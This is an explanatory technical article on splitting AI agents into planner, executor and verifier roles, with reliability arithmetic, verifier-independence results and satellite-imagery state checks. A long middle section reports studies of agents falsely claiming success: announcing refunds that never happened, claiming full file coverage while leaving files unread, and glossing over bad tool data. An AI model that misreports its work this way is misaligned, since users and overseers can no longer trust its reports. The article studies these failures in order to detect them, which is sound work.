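# Splitting AI agents into planner, executor and verifier for analysis over structured state

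## Planner, executor and verifier, and the state they share

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. A tool is any program the model can run by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a database query or a few lines of Python. A tool call is one such request with its result. When an agent analyses data, each call tends to change the data that later calls use. In the planner–executor–verifier design, the planner splits the task into steps, the executor calls the tools, and the verifier accepts or rejects each result before a later step builds on it.

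### One table, three tool calls

Suppose an agent starts with a table of readings from a small weather network and has to find the average March rainfall at the northern stations.

| station | month | rain_mm |
|---|---|---|
| A | March | 40 |
| B | March | 60 |
| C | March | 20 |
| A | April | 90 |

A second table gives each station's region. A and B are in the north and C is in the south, but B has two entries because somebody renamed the station and left the old entry in place.

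The agent filters the readings to March, which leaves three rows, and joins them to the station list to give each row a region. B's reading matches two entries in the list, so it appears twice and the table grows to four rows. The agent then averages the northern rows, 40, 60 and 60, and reports 53.3 mm instead of the correct 50 mm.

The structured state is data held in named fields that a program can read, here the tables and their recorded properties (units, dates, source, version). An intermediate state is the structured state after one step and before the final answer, such as the three-row or four-row table. The trace is the agent's written record of the run, including its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a sequence of triples (aᵢ, oᵢ, Dᵢ). Action aᵢ leaves the data in state Dᵢ, and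 the agent receives an observation oᵢ that shows only part of Dᵢ, so it may never see the duplicate row.

The figure of 53.3 is a silent error, a wrong result returned in the usual form with no failure reported. Errors often start well before they cause a visible failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

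### Who reads, writes and decides

| Role | Reads | Writes | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | the whole task; a description of the data and tools | the plan | the steps, their order and what each must produce |
| Executor | its own step and the data that step needs | the structured state, through tool calls | how to carry out the step |
| Verifier | the condition for the step and the state after it | a verdict | whether later steps may use the result |

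For the rainfall task, the planner would attach a condition to the join that the number of rows must not change. The executor would run the join, and the verifier would reject the result because it has four rows instead of the original three.

The verifier checks the table but does not repair it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) makes verification read-only, so that repeating a check cannot do damage, and adds the verdict "unknown" for cases where a change may not be visible yet. The verdict must also bind the executor. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a design in which ordinary program code enforces every rejection. Each level of the task allows a limited number of rejections, after which the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

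The row count is a programmed check, a test run as code that gives the same outcome each time on the same input. Deciding whether a station list looks out of date calls for a model-based check, in which a language model reads and judges the result. Programmed checks take little compute, but Afoud and Wu point out that they miss any error that their condition does not cover.

Long before language models, planning programs of the early 1970s listed what must hold before each action and what holds after it. *ReWOO* (2023) split a language-model system into a Planner that wrote the steps in advance, Workers that ran the tools and a Solver that composed the answer. It had no verifier, though telling the Solver to use the evidence "with caution" improved results. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) assigned external critics to check the plans that a model guesses.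 *BMW Agents* (Crawford, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework built for the car maker that has all three roles. Its verifier returned true or false on the finished result and, to prevent bias, saw neither the plan nor the partial results, so intermediate states went unchecked. *Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (Munir, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a formal state record for satellite data, lists the three-role pipeline among the widely adopted designs.

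### What "separate" can mean

Planner, executor and verifier are roles, each a set of duties, and one model can fill all three. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, recommends that an automated verifier use a different prompt, persona or model from the planner. These options protect against different things, though the guide presents them as if they were interchangeable.

The verifier may be only the same model with a separate prompt telling it to act as a reviewer. If it works in the same conversation, it can still see the executor's reasoning. A fresh session removes that reasoning, but the results so far are modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against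 21.7% for a second review in the old session. A single review in the old session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh-session score to tell the two apart.

Using a separate model as the verifier addresses a bias that remains even when a model checks its own work in a fresh session. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models judge wrong answers about medical images without telling them who wrote each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a company's study of its own product, replaced a small, specially trained verifier with the model that had edited the spreadsheets. The number of tasks rescued by checking fell from six to two, out of 400. Those numbers are small, and Dastidar calls the experiment preliminary.

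The operating system should enforce each role's access rights, because a verifier can ignore a prompt telling it not to change the table but cannot get around a read-only permission. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which no single role can read the full requirements, change the work and also certify it. This separation does not improve the verifier's judgement. Verifiers in the benchmark still approved 49% of the submissions that failed its hidden test of correctness.

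### What makes an intermediate state checkable

A verifier with its own model and its own permissions still needs something to test. Three conditions have to hold.

For a program to check a property, the property must be in a named field. A program can compare row counts from before and after a join, but it cannot compare two paragraphs about the join. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the roles exchange only objects that fit a declared format, and a malformed object counts as no evidence.

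The condition must also be set independently of the result. An executor that has seen four rows can choose a test that those rows pass, such as checking that every row has a region. Sun and colleagues guard against this by showing the component that writes the acceptance conditions only the task and a description of the starting state, so it cannot weaken the conditions to match what the executor produced.

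Finally, the verifier needs evidence other than the executor's account. Sun and colleagues distinguish "record" evidence, which comes from the logged tool calls, from "world" evidence, which comes from checking the delivered files and data. If a condition requires world evidence, record evidence can neither satisfy nor refute it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate applications through the screen, adds that the verifier must see evidence of the change itself, because an agent may report success for something that was already true when it began.

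Sun and colleagues tested their approach on command-line tasks, with five finished runs per task. In 36 tasks, some runs had passed and others had failed. Their verifier ranked a passing run at the top in 30 of these, while the same model did so in 24 when it scored only the transcripts. The comparison somewhat favors their verifier because a tie at the top counted as a success if it included a passing run, and a ranking built on five verdicts easily produces ties.

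The closing note in the trace of the rainfall run might state that the March readings were selected, that each was matched to its region, and that the northern average of 53.3 mm lies within the range of the readings. All of that is true, but the note has no field for the number of rows. Its only test, the range check, came after the result, and almost any wrong average would pass it. The tool outputs in the trace did come from the tools, but they cover only the calls the executor chose to make. It never requested a row count, so reading the trace more carefully would not supply one.

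Conditions on single steps can still miss a fault in how the steps fit together. Afoud and Wu describe a four-step question about a navigator's son in which the second step returned a person and the third step treated it as a region. Every check passed because each result was non-empty, had the type its own step required, and appeared in a source paragraph. A condition that each step's output type match the next step's input type would have stopped the chain without a model call.

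### The reliability arithmetic

If each step is right with probability p, and the steps fail independently, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, a ten-step analysis succeeds about 60% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula as a baseline, then shows that real models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. The formula still explains why splitting a task is risky by itself. Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, concludes from the same multiplication that decomposition can only lose reliability unless a check restores it at each boundary.

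Now add a verifier with a false acceptance rate of m, which is the share of wrong results that it approves. Suppose it rejects no correct results and allows one independent retry, which nobody checks again. A step can then end up right in two ways. Either the first attempt is right, with probability p, or the first attempt is wrong, the verifier catches it and the retry is right, with probability (1 − p)(1 − m)p. Together:

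p′ = p + (1 − p)(1 − m)p

With p = 0.95 and m = 0.5 this gives 0.974 per step, and over ten steps success rises from 0.60 to 0.77.

Real verifiers also have a false rejection rate f, the share of correct results they reject. If a retry is as likely to be correct as a first attempt, the formula becomes p′ = p[1 + (1 − p)(1 − m − f)]. The gain disappears when f reaches 1 − m, where the verifier rejects correct and wrong results at the same rate. Dastidar's version of the model drops this assumption about retries and gives separate rates for repairing a wrong result and for spoiling a right one. The spoiling rate matters a good deal, because at p = 0.95 there are nineteen right results for every wrong one, and even a small f sends many right results back for needless correction.

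| Assumptions | One step right | Ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.950 | 0.60 |
| Verifier misses half of the errors | 0.974 | 0.77 |
| It also refuses 10% of correct results | 0.969 | 0.73 |
| Half of those needless corrections spoil the result | 0.926 | 0.46 |
| No false rejections, but a retry after an error is right only 21% of the time | 0.955 | 0.63 |
| The same, and the verifier misses 71% of the errors | 0.953 | 0.62 |

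A system that halts at a rejection instead of retrying will stop some runs that contain no errors. If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps (f = 0.1), only 35% of runs whose ten steps are all correct would reach the end.

The miss rate may be higher than one half. Dastidar's spreadsheet checker caught about 20% of the failing tasks and repaired about three quarters of those it caught. The company's system beat the model alone by 11 points, but only 1.5 of those points came from the checking step, according to an ablation (an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution).

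The last two rows of the table use figures from Jin and colleagues to show what happens when executor and verifier share errors. When their models solved a question again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, 79% of the new answers repeated that error or agreed with it, so at most 21% of such retries can be right. The models also accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. The study tested small open models on medical images, which are a hard case for them, so the numbers will not carry over directly to tabular data. They do show how much of the gain from 0.60 to 0.77 depends on the verifier's errors being independent of the executor's.

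The overlap has a formula of its own. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same false claim. The chance that both accept it is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and 5% if the better model's errors all fall among the other's. One would expect a verifier from a different model family to help. Across 15 open-weight models it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, yet joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second way of reading the models' internal states showed a slight rise. The accuracy of the verifier mattered more than its family. A better executor does not settle the matter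 either, since *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and that verifiers have more trouble detecting the errors that remain.

Adding more verifiers of the same kind runs into the same limit. In Aksu's simulation, which assumes independent checks, two checks lift a solver from 55% to 98%. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how correlation affects such a series. If half of the initial answers are right and each check catches 70% of the errors, five independent checks leave 99.8% of the accepted answers correct, but a correlation of 0.3 between the checks' verdicts lowers this to 95.3%. The errors that survive the first checks are the ones that checks of this kind miss, so each further check catches fewer. If all the checks miss the same tenth of the errors, adding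 more cannot raise the share of accepted answers that are correct above 91%.

Han advises changing the model family, the kind of input or the source of evidence instead of adding more of the same checks. Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues suggest that changing the model family alone is unlikely to help much. A new source of evidence helps more with the rainfall table, because a program that counts rows before and after the join does not depend on whatever led the executor to trust the station list.

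## Agents that report success when the task has failed

The rainfall agent put a wrong average into a report that looked normal. An agent can also write a normal-looking report when it has changed nothing. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that announces an updated reservation and a $686 refund when the airline's database has no record of either. Advani calls it false success when an agent claims that it completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it did not.

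### How often the claim is false

Advani used two benchmarks. The first, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds a telecom company to an earlier set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. One language model plays the agent and another plays the customer. A grader, a programmed test hidden from the agent, then inspects the final state.

Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight model families, of which 1,730 had failed, and sorted the failures by the agent's last message. A program searched each message for claims of success such as "has been processed" and for admissions such as "I cannot" or a handover to a human. A failed run with a claim and no admission counted as a false success. There were 616 false successes, 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. Another 753 failures contained only an admission, and 361 contained both kinds of phrase or neither.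 Human labels matched the program's on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

The label covers both an agent that reported a refund it never issued and one that issued the wrong refund and truthfully reported issuing it, because the program compared the last message with the grader's verdict and not with the individual tool calls. A verifier has to stop both failures, but searching for a missing record would find only the first.

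The second benchmark, AppWorld, sets tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. The agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database field when it finishes, so identifying its claim requires no interpretation of phrases. Programmed tests inspect the apps to determine whether the task succeeded. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry.

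That figure depends on which failures are counted. Advani left out two of the four agent designs, because they never wrote "fail", and also left out runs that stopped without an entry. Under the two remaining designs, 1,042 runs stopped that way, and counting them as failures would lower the share to 49%. Someone who receives a report of success needs to know how often such reports are false, which was 71% of the 2,014 times these agents wrote "success". The models were old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. On τ²-bench, newer models completed most of the tasks, and there were 8,146 real successes compared with the 616 false ones.

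Newer models still misreport their work on long tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, and used the tool calls to determine which files each agent had read. A file counted as read if the agent had seen one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, it explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

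Agents that falsely claimed a complete review were misreporting their work rather than its outcome, but they also missed more defects. They missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates are probably lower on easier work.

When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate to subagents, the agents covered every file more often. However, in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, the agents did not disclose the gap. The researchers had instructed the agents to divide the review among subagents, but had not assigned any of them to compare the list of files with the log of what they had opened.

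### Why longer reasoning did not help

On τ²-bench, the share of failures in which the agent reported success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it acts. Advani read Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning and found that it gave reasons why the requested action should have worked, then reported that it had, without querying the database in between. Its reasoning in these runs averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models.

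This explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison of lengths is between one model and others, but a comparison with the same model's honest runs would be more informative. In any case, longer reasoning without a new tool call adds no evidence about the state.

### The telecom exception

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has tools to read and change the settings on a simulated phone. If the agent says the connection works, the customer can check the phone. False success fell to 3% of failures in the telecom tasks.

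| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 393 of 1,797 | 895 of 4,029 | 442 of 4,050 |
| False successes among failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Customer's tools | none | none | 15 to read, 15 to change |
| Conversations in which the simulated customer made an error | 47% | 40% | 16% |

The drop is large, but it can't be attributed to independent checking alone. Advani presents it as an observation, not a causal result, because only one domain is of this kind and the 3% figure is based on 15 runs.

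The tasks also differ in how visible a failure is. A telecom run passes if specified conditions hold at the end, such as the phone having service, so after a failed repair the phone usually still does not work. An airline agent that changes the wrong booking may get no sign of trouble. Some telecom tasks require a transfer to a human, and Advani's program counts transfers as admissions of failure.

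The program's phrases are mostly about bookings, orders and refunds, so it may miss some false claims about a phone. But this can hardly explain the whole drop. Only 18% of telecom failures were in the ambiguous group, and counting them all as false successes would raise the share to 21%, less than half the airline figure.

Barres and colleagues' benchmark could be used for part of a better experiment. In its "no-user" mode, the agent receives a written ticket and operates the phone itself. Counting false successes with and without the user would keep the tasks and the grader the same. But the two modes differ in both who operates the phone and who inspects it, so the experiment also needs a third version in which the customer can read the phone's state but not change it.

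The no-user mode has so far been used to measure success, not false claims. Success rates fell by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini when the agent had to guide a customer instead of working alone. Those models are old, but the drop illustrates that a second role brings communication problems along with any checking it does.

### Asking another model to read the trace

A second model that reads the trace is a simpler remedy than a second party with tools. Advani gave five models about 300 τ²-bench runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The measure was the probability that a judge scored a false success below a real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. The best judge reached 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the required actions, did not improve on that.

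The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete. Among failed runs, they rated those that ended by admitting failure as more likely to have failed than those that ended by falsely claiming success. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) likewise found that an agent's written reasoning alone can sway a model that judges its work. A separate verifier has the same weakness if it relies on the executor's account, as some TeamBench verifiers do when they repeat the executor's claim.

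Advani reports even lower scores for judges on AppWorld, but that test cannot support the conclusion because it contained only failed runs. "Not completed" was always the right answer, and a judge that gave it every time with equal confidence would have scored 0.5, the same as guessing.

A small classifier trained on word frequencies did much better than the judges on τ²-bench. It scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. If people reviewed a tenth of all runs, using the classifier to choose them would catch 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. Its score also fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. The classifier detects the language of false claims in a particular setting and has no access to the database. Advani recommends using it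 to choose which runs people should review, and checking the state directly where the stakes are higher.

### Looking, detecting and repairing

Agents that work at a command line can check the state themselves, by running a test or opening the file they have just written. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for ten agents on 89 tasks, with three runs of each task. Three language models read each trace, marked the point at which the agent first had a complete answer, and classified the first round of checks after it. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the grader, so that they could compare the result of the agent's own check with the grader's.

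The method distinguishes three kinds of failure: the agent does not check for errors, it checks but misses the error, or it finds the error but cannot fix it. The agents began a check in 99.5% of cases, without instructions to do so.

Detection was much weaker, with the first round of checks exposing 61.4% of the wrong answers and a false acceptance rate of about 38%. Of the errors that the checks flagged, 92.7% were real, and about nine in ten correct answers passed. But because most first answers were wrong, an answer that passed still had only a 52% chance of being right, up from 32% before the check.

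Some of those passes came from very weak tests that the agents had chosen for their own answers. The researchers counted a check as successful if the agent confirmed that a file existed and nothing else in the round revealed an error.

Repair was the third weak point. Agents ended with a correct solution in 49.4% of the cases where a check had correctly exposed an error. An error counted as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it, so some of the failures counted under repair were cases where the agent never noticed the error.

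| Agent's model | First answer right | Wrong answers exposed | Exposed errors repaired | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| Average of ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than the small Qwen model, but its first check exposed a smaller share of them. This fits the finding in *Variation in Verification* that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. GPT-5.5's advantage came from its first answers and its repairs. Across the ten agents, repair rate and final score had a correlation of 0.98, though greater general ability would raise both.

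The 38% covers only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5 improved by 29 points between its first and final answers. Multiplying its rates for wrong answers, exposure and repair accounts for only about 19 of those points, so later work must have corrected errors that the first round missed. A system that accepts a result at the first pass would remove the agent's later chances to correct errors.

Training can make a model better at checking its own work without a separate verifier. Luo and colleagues let a small model produce an answer, had a stronger model take over to check and repair it, and trained the small model on the stronger model's part of the successful runs. The success rate of Qwen3.5-27B rose from 46% to 63%, compared with 55% after training on the stronger model's complete runs of the same tasks. This is probably because a model has to learn to find its own kinds of mistakes,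 which differ from its teacher's.

### When the tool returns wrong data

Tools can also cause errors by returning a wrong value in the correct format, and data-science agents encounter similar silent errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared three faults that produced an error message with one that did not. Agents detected the three at nearly the same rate, although each called for a different response, but detected the silent one 32 percentage points less often. They missed the silent fault in 41% of trials, and in some of those they glossed over the inconsistency in their report to the user.

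Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested what happens after such an error enters the record. They took recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows and stopped each at an intermediate value that affected the result. The agent then continued from one of three versions of the record, containing the correct value, a plausible wrong one or a visible failure. The comparison covers 167 such values and ten models, and holds the task, earlier steps and available tools constant.

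The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with a visible failure, and 28% to 40% with the wrong value. A model judged success more strictly than human readers did, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the completion rates themselves.

In one run, the researchers changed the category of an article in a user's reading history from finance to pets. GLM-5.2 looked at summaries of the user's videos, which concerned neither finance nor pets, and took the absence of finance as confirmation of an interest in cats. It then recommended canned food and litter.

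The models flagged and acted on between 21% and 34% of the wrong values. They did so for 34% of the shifted numbers, but only 10% of the categories that were too broad or too narrow. A category such as "pets" is valid by itself and looks wrong only beside the rest of the user's history, so a verifier needs a condition that compares the two.

Calling the original tool again would have helped, because Zhang and colleagues arranged for a repeated call to return uncorrupted data. Agents repeated the call in only 147 runs, about 9% of those with a wrong value. The new call returned the correct value in 87 of them and something that matched neither the correct nor the corrupted value in the other 60. Among runs where the agent noticed the problem, the success rate was 66% if it repeated the call and 39% if it did not. The agents chose when to repeat a call, so easier cases may account for part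 of that difference.

A third of the agents that noticed the error and repeated the call still failed. One of them recovered the correct start and end times of a live video session and used them to fetch the right comments. It then invented a ten-minute "warm-up" period and picked the last comment from that period instead. A verifier that checked only the recovered times would have missed the mistake. It would also have had to test whether the final answer used those times.

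Zhang and colleagues then added a step, the State Checker, that required the model to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy and whether to verify it before using it. They tested this with three models on 81 of the altered values. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their success rates rose by less. With the check, GLM-5.2 repeated calls more than three times as often. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but completed no more tasks.

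Agents often fail to recover from an error even when it has been detected. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents that work across several computer applications, giving them no hint, a notice that something was wrong, or the location of the error. The notice mainly helped agents that had misread something on the screen, because they reread it. Even when told the location, frontier models failed to recover from 58% to 69% of the faulty states.

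The State Checker is also not a separate verifier, because the same model reflected on the result, decided whether to act and finished the task. No program forced it to use the corrected value. The check helped only when a second call returned better data than the first. If a tool returns the same wrong value every time, repeating the call will appear to confirm the error, so the check needs a different source.

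## Satellite image analysis, with a proposed state record and five kinds of check

An agent that analyses satellite images can check its results against a separate source, the image file, which normally records the coordinate system, pixel size and date. In April 2026, Munir and colleagues proposed that an agent keep such properties in a formal state record, and that a verifier test each change to the record. Their position paper reports no experiment and gives no values for the weights and threshold in its formulas, so evidence about the design has to come from other work.

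The paper argues that general-purpose agents rely on assumptions that fail in satellite image analysis: that an agent can undo a bad step, that errors show up near the step that caused them, and that consistent reasoning is usually correct. For example, resampling an image to larger pixels discards detail that no later step can restore, yet the output still looks like an ordinary map.

### The nine fields

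Suppose an agent has to estimate how much land a river flooded. It compares radar images from before and after the flood and produces a map of flooded pixels, each 10 m wide. It then resamples the map to 20 m pixels to fit a land-use map. The state record would now hold nine fields:

| Field | What it holds | Flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Data (x) | the current image, map or table | a map with 10,000 flooded pixels |
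| Coordinate system (c) | how positions in the file relate to places on the ground | a local grid in metres |
| Resolution (r) | the width of a pixel | 20 m |
| Extent (e) | the area covered | one river district |
| Time window (τ) | the dates of the observations | one week before the flood and two days after |
| Sensor (m) | the kind of measurement | radar |
| Uncertainty (u) | how far to trust the data | low confidence under trees |
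| Provenance (p) | the sources and how the data came about | two named images and the version of the flood-mapping program |
| Tool history (h) | the calls so far | mapped the flood, then resampled from 10 m to 20 m |

In symbols, the state after step t is

sₜ = (xₜ, cₜ, rₜ, eₜ, τₜ, mₜ, uₜ, pₜ, hₜ)

An action aₜ = (κₜ, θₜ) consists of a tool κ and its arguments θ, here the resampling program and the new pixel size. Running the tool leads to the next state:

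sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the next state is drawn from a probability distribution. Cropping a map has a predictable result, but a program that removes clouds may also remove a bright roof. Resampling should change the data, resolution and tool history, but not the time window. A verifier given this rule can reject a resampling step that changes the dates.

Before each call, a test decides whether the call is admissible at all:

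g(s, a) = 1[φ_crs ∧ φ_ext ∧ φ_res ∧ φ_temp ∧ φ_mod ∧ φ_prov]

The six conditions concern the coordinate system, extent, resolution, dates, sensor and provenance. The sign ∧ means "and", so g is 1 if all six hold and 0 otherwise. A call that computes a vegetation index from a radar image fails the sensor condition, because the index needs bands of light that radar does not record. The test does not check uncertainty, so it never blocks a call merely because its input is unreliable.

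### A flood four times too small

The agent now converts pixels to area. A 20 m pixel covers 400 m², so 10,000 of them cover 4 km². But the agent still uses 100 m² per pixel, which was correct before resampling, and reports 1 km².

The trace remains coherent. It identifies the two radar images and gives the correct number of flooded pixels, and the multiplication is correct. A flood of 1 km² is plausible, so a range check would pass it. The call was also admissible, since the map had everything an area calculation needs.

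A program can catch the error by squaring the 20 m recorded in the resolution field, multiplying by the pixel count and comparing the resulting area with the agent's figure. The tool history lists the resampling step that caused the mismatch.

This check works only if the pixel size in the record is right. If the executor fills in the record from memory, it may write 10 m there too, and the check will accept the wrong area. A program should therefore read the pixel size from the file after every call.

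The check also needs the coordinate system. Web Mercator, the projection behind most online maps, stretches lengths to about twice their true size at 60° north. A pixel with a nominal width of 20 m covers only about 10 m of ground there, so 10,000 of them cover about 1 km². A verifier that used only the resolution field would reject that correct answer.

Some errors involve information that the nine fields don't record. In tests of *GISclaw* (2026), an agent system for map analysis, a loading tool returned an image as a two-dimensional array instead of a three-dimensional one. The agent asked for a spectral band, got a row of pixels and computed wrong values without any error message. GPT-5.4 spent 35 rounds looking for the cause and did not find it. After the developers fixed the tool, the same model needed three rounds. A state record would have helped only if it included the array's shape,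 which is not one of the proposed fields.

### Five audits and one score

After each call, the verifier applies five groups of checks, or audits, to the change from one state to the next.

| Audit | What it checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | coordinate systems match and images line up | the second image lies 50 m off, so dry riverbanks look flooded |
| Temporal | dates suit the question and seasons are comparable | the "before" image comes from the dry season, so normal winter water counts as flood |
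| Physical | values are possible and units agree | the agent counts 100 m² for a 20 m pixel |
| Provenance | sources, tool versions and settings are on record | nobody can tell which threshold separated water from land |
| Statistical | confidence is realistic and the data resemble what the tool was built for | a model trained on European rivers maps a mangrove coast |

Each audit gives a score ν between 0 and 1. The verifier multiplies each score by a weight λ and adds the results:

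V = λ_geom ν_geom + λ_temp ν_temp + λ_phys ν_phys + λ_prov ν_prov + λ_stat ν_stat

Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a normalised score Ṽ, also between 0 and 1. Pipeline integrity is then the share of a run's T steps whose score reaches a threshold δ:

PI = (1/T) Σ 1[Ṽₜ ≥ δ]

The flood calculation passes four audits and fails the physical one, so it scores 0.8 when the audits are weighted equally. The verifier accepts it if the threshold is 0.75. If the other steps are sound, pipeline integrity is 1, the maximum, even though the reported area is a quarter of the real area.

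The score could be even higher, because the proposal does not specify how an audit combines its tests. If the physical audit averaged three tests (possible ranges, meaningful quantities and consistent units), the unit error would lower that audit's score only to 0.67 and the total to 0.93.

Changing the weights only partly solves the problem. A single audit that scores 0 can make a step fail if it carries more than 1 − δ of the total weight. At a threshold of 0.75, that is more than a quarter of the weight, which at most three of the five audits can have. Adding audits makes the problem worse, since one failure among ten equally weighted audits still leaves a score of 0.9.

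A comparison with a strict rule, which requires every audit to reach 0.5, shows that a higher threshold has its own problems.

| Case | Average, threshold 0.75 | Average, threshold 0.85 | Every audit must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit at 0, four at 1 | accepts (0.80) | rejects | rejects |
| One audit at 0.3, four at 1 | accepts (0.86) | accepts | rejects |
| All five audits at 0.84 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
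| Correct steps refused, if each audit wrongly gives 0 in 2% of cases and 1 otherwise | 0.4% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

As the last row shows, the strict rule would falsely reject at least one step in 55% of entirely correct eight-step runs, if the audits' mistakes are independent. Averaging with a threshold of 0.75 avoids nearly all of these false rejections because two audits would have to wrongly reject at once.

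This suggests treating the audits differently. A program that compares pixel sizes makes few mistakes, so a failed check can be final. The statistical audit produces an estimate, so a low score is better treated as a reason to look for more evidence. Munir and colleagues already use a strict rule for admissibility and describe their formulas as conceptual patterns, so applying that rule to the exact checks after a call would be a small change.

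Pipeline integrity averages a second time, over steps. Even with a threshold that catches the unit error, an eight-step run would score 0.875, which is high for a run with a wrong answer. The paper also offers a measure that can give earlier inconsistencies more weight. The stated reason is that they affect more of what follows. With that weighting, an error in the final conversion would count least.

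### A strict rule in use

*GeoContra* (Xiao, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) presents a system for general map analysis. Each task comes with a contract, a file that lists the data sets, their coordinate systems, the expected output, the operations the program must use and the shortcuts it must avoid. One set of checks examines the agent's program before it runs. Others inspect the output and confirm that the program used the right kind of operation, such as routing along streets for a task about travel time. The system accepts a program only if it runs and has no violations. Otherwise the model receives the list of violations and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. VeriMAP, a later case, also rejects on any violation.

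On 7,079 tasks with map data from the Boston area, the share of programs without violations rose by about 30 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4, to 77.5%, and by about 24 points for Kimi-K2.5, to 81.5%. Xiao and colleagues call this share "spatial correctness", but they measure it with the same checks that guided the repairs. A wrong result that passes these checks counts as correct, so the false acceptance rate is unknown. The comparison also favours the system because its first prompt listed the constraints and required methods, while the baseline's prompt did not.

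The gains show that models can repair violations when a program identifies them, but not that the contracts contain the right conditions. An area of 1 km² is positive and plausible, so a contract that checked only for possible values would miss the flood error. The contract would need a condition that ties area to pixel size.

### Right steps and wrong answers

Benchmarks of satellite-analysis agents give some idea of how often the steps go wrong, though most compare an agent's steps with an expert's instead of testing the state. In *Earth-Agent*, Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 248 questions, with 104 tools and 13,729 images. Experts had written a worked solution for each question. The researchers scored the final answers and measured how closely the agent's tool calls followed the expert's.

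Each model received every question twice, once as a plain request and once with guidance on the steps. The guidance improved the order of tool calls for all 13 models, but it raised final accuracy for only seven. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 66% to 62%.

This is partly because the step scores measure how closely an agent's steps match the expert's, so an agent that reaches the right answer by another valid route loses points. The strictest score counts only the tool calls before the first mismatch with the expert's in either tool or arguments. On this score, GPT-5 reproduced 26% of the expert's steps, while it answered 66% of the questions correctly.

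A right answer is also weak evidence of a sound workflow. Without any tools, the models answered about 37% of the questions correctly, probably partly because some questions are multiple choice. LLaMA-4 answered 45% correctly while using only 17% of the tools the experts used.

Feng and colleagues also sorted the agents' errors into five types: calling tools until the step limit, calling tools that do not exist, opening files that do not exist, passing invalid arguments, and system failures. None of these covers a valid call that leaves the wrong state, so the flood agent's mistake would appear in the final score but not in the error analysis.

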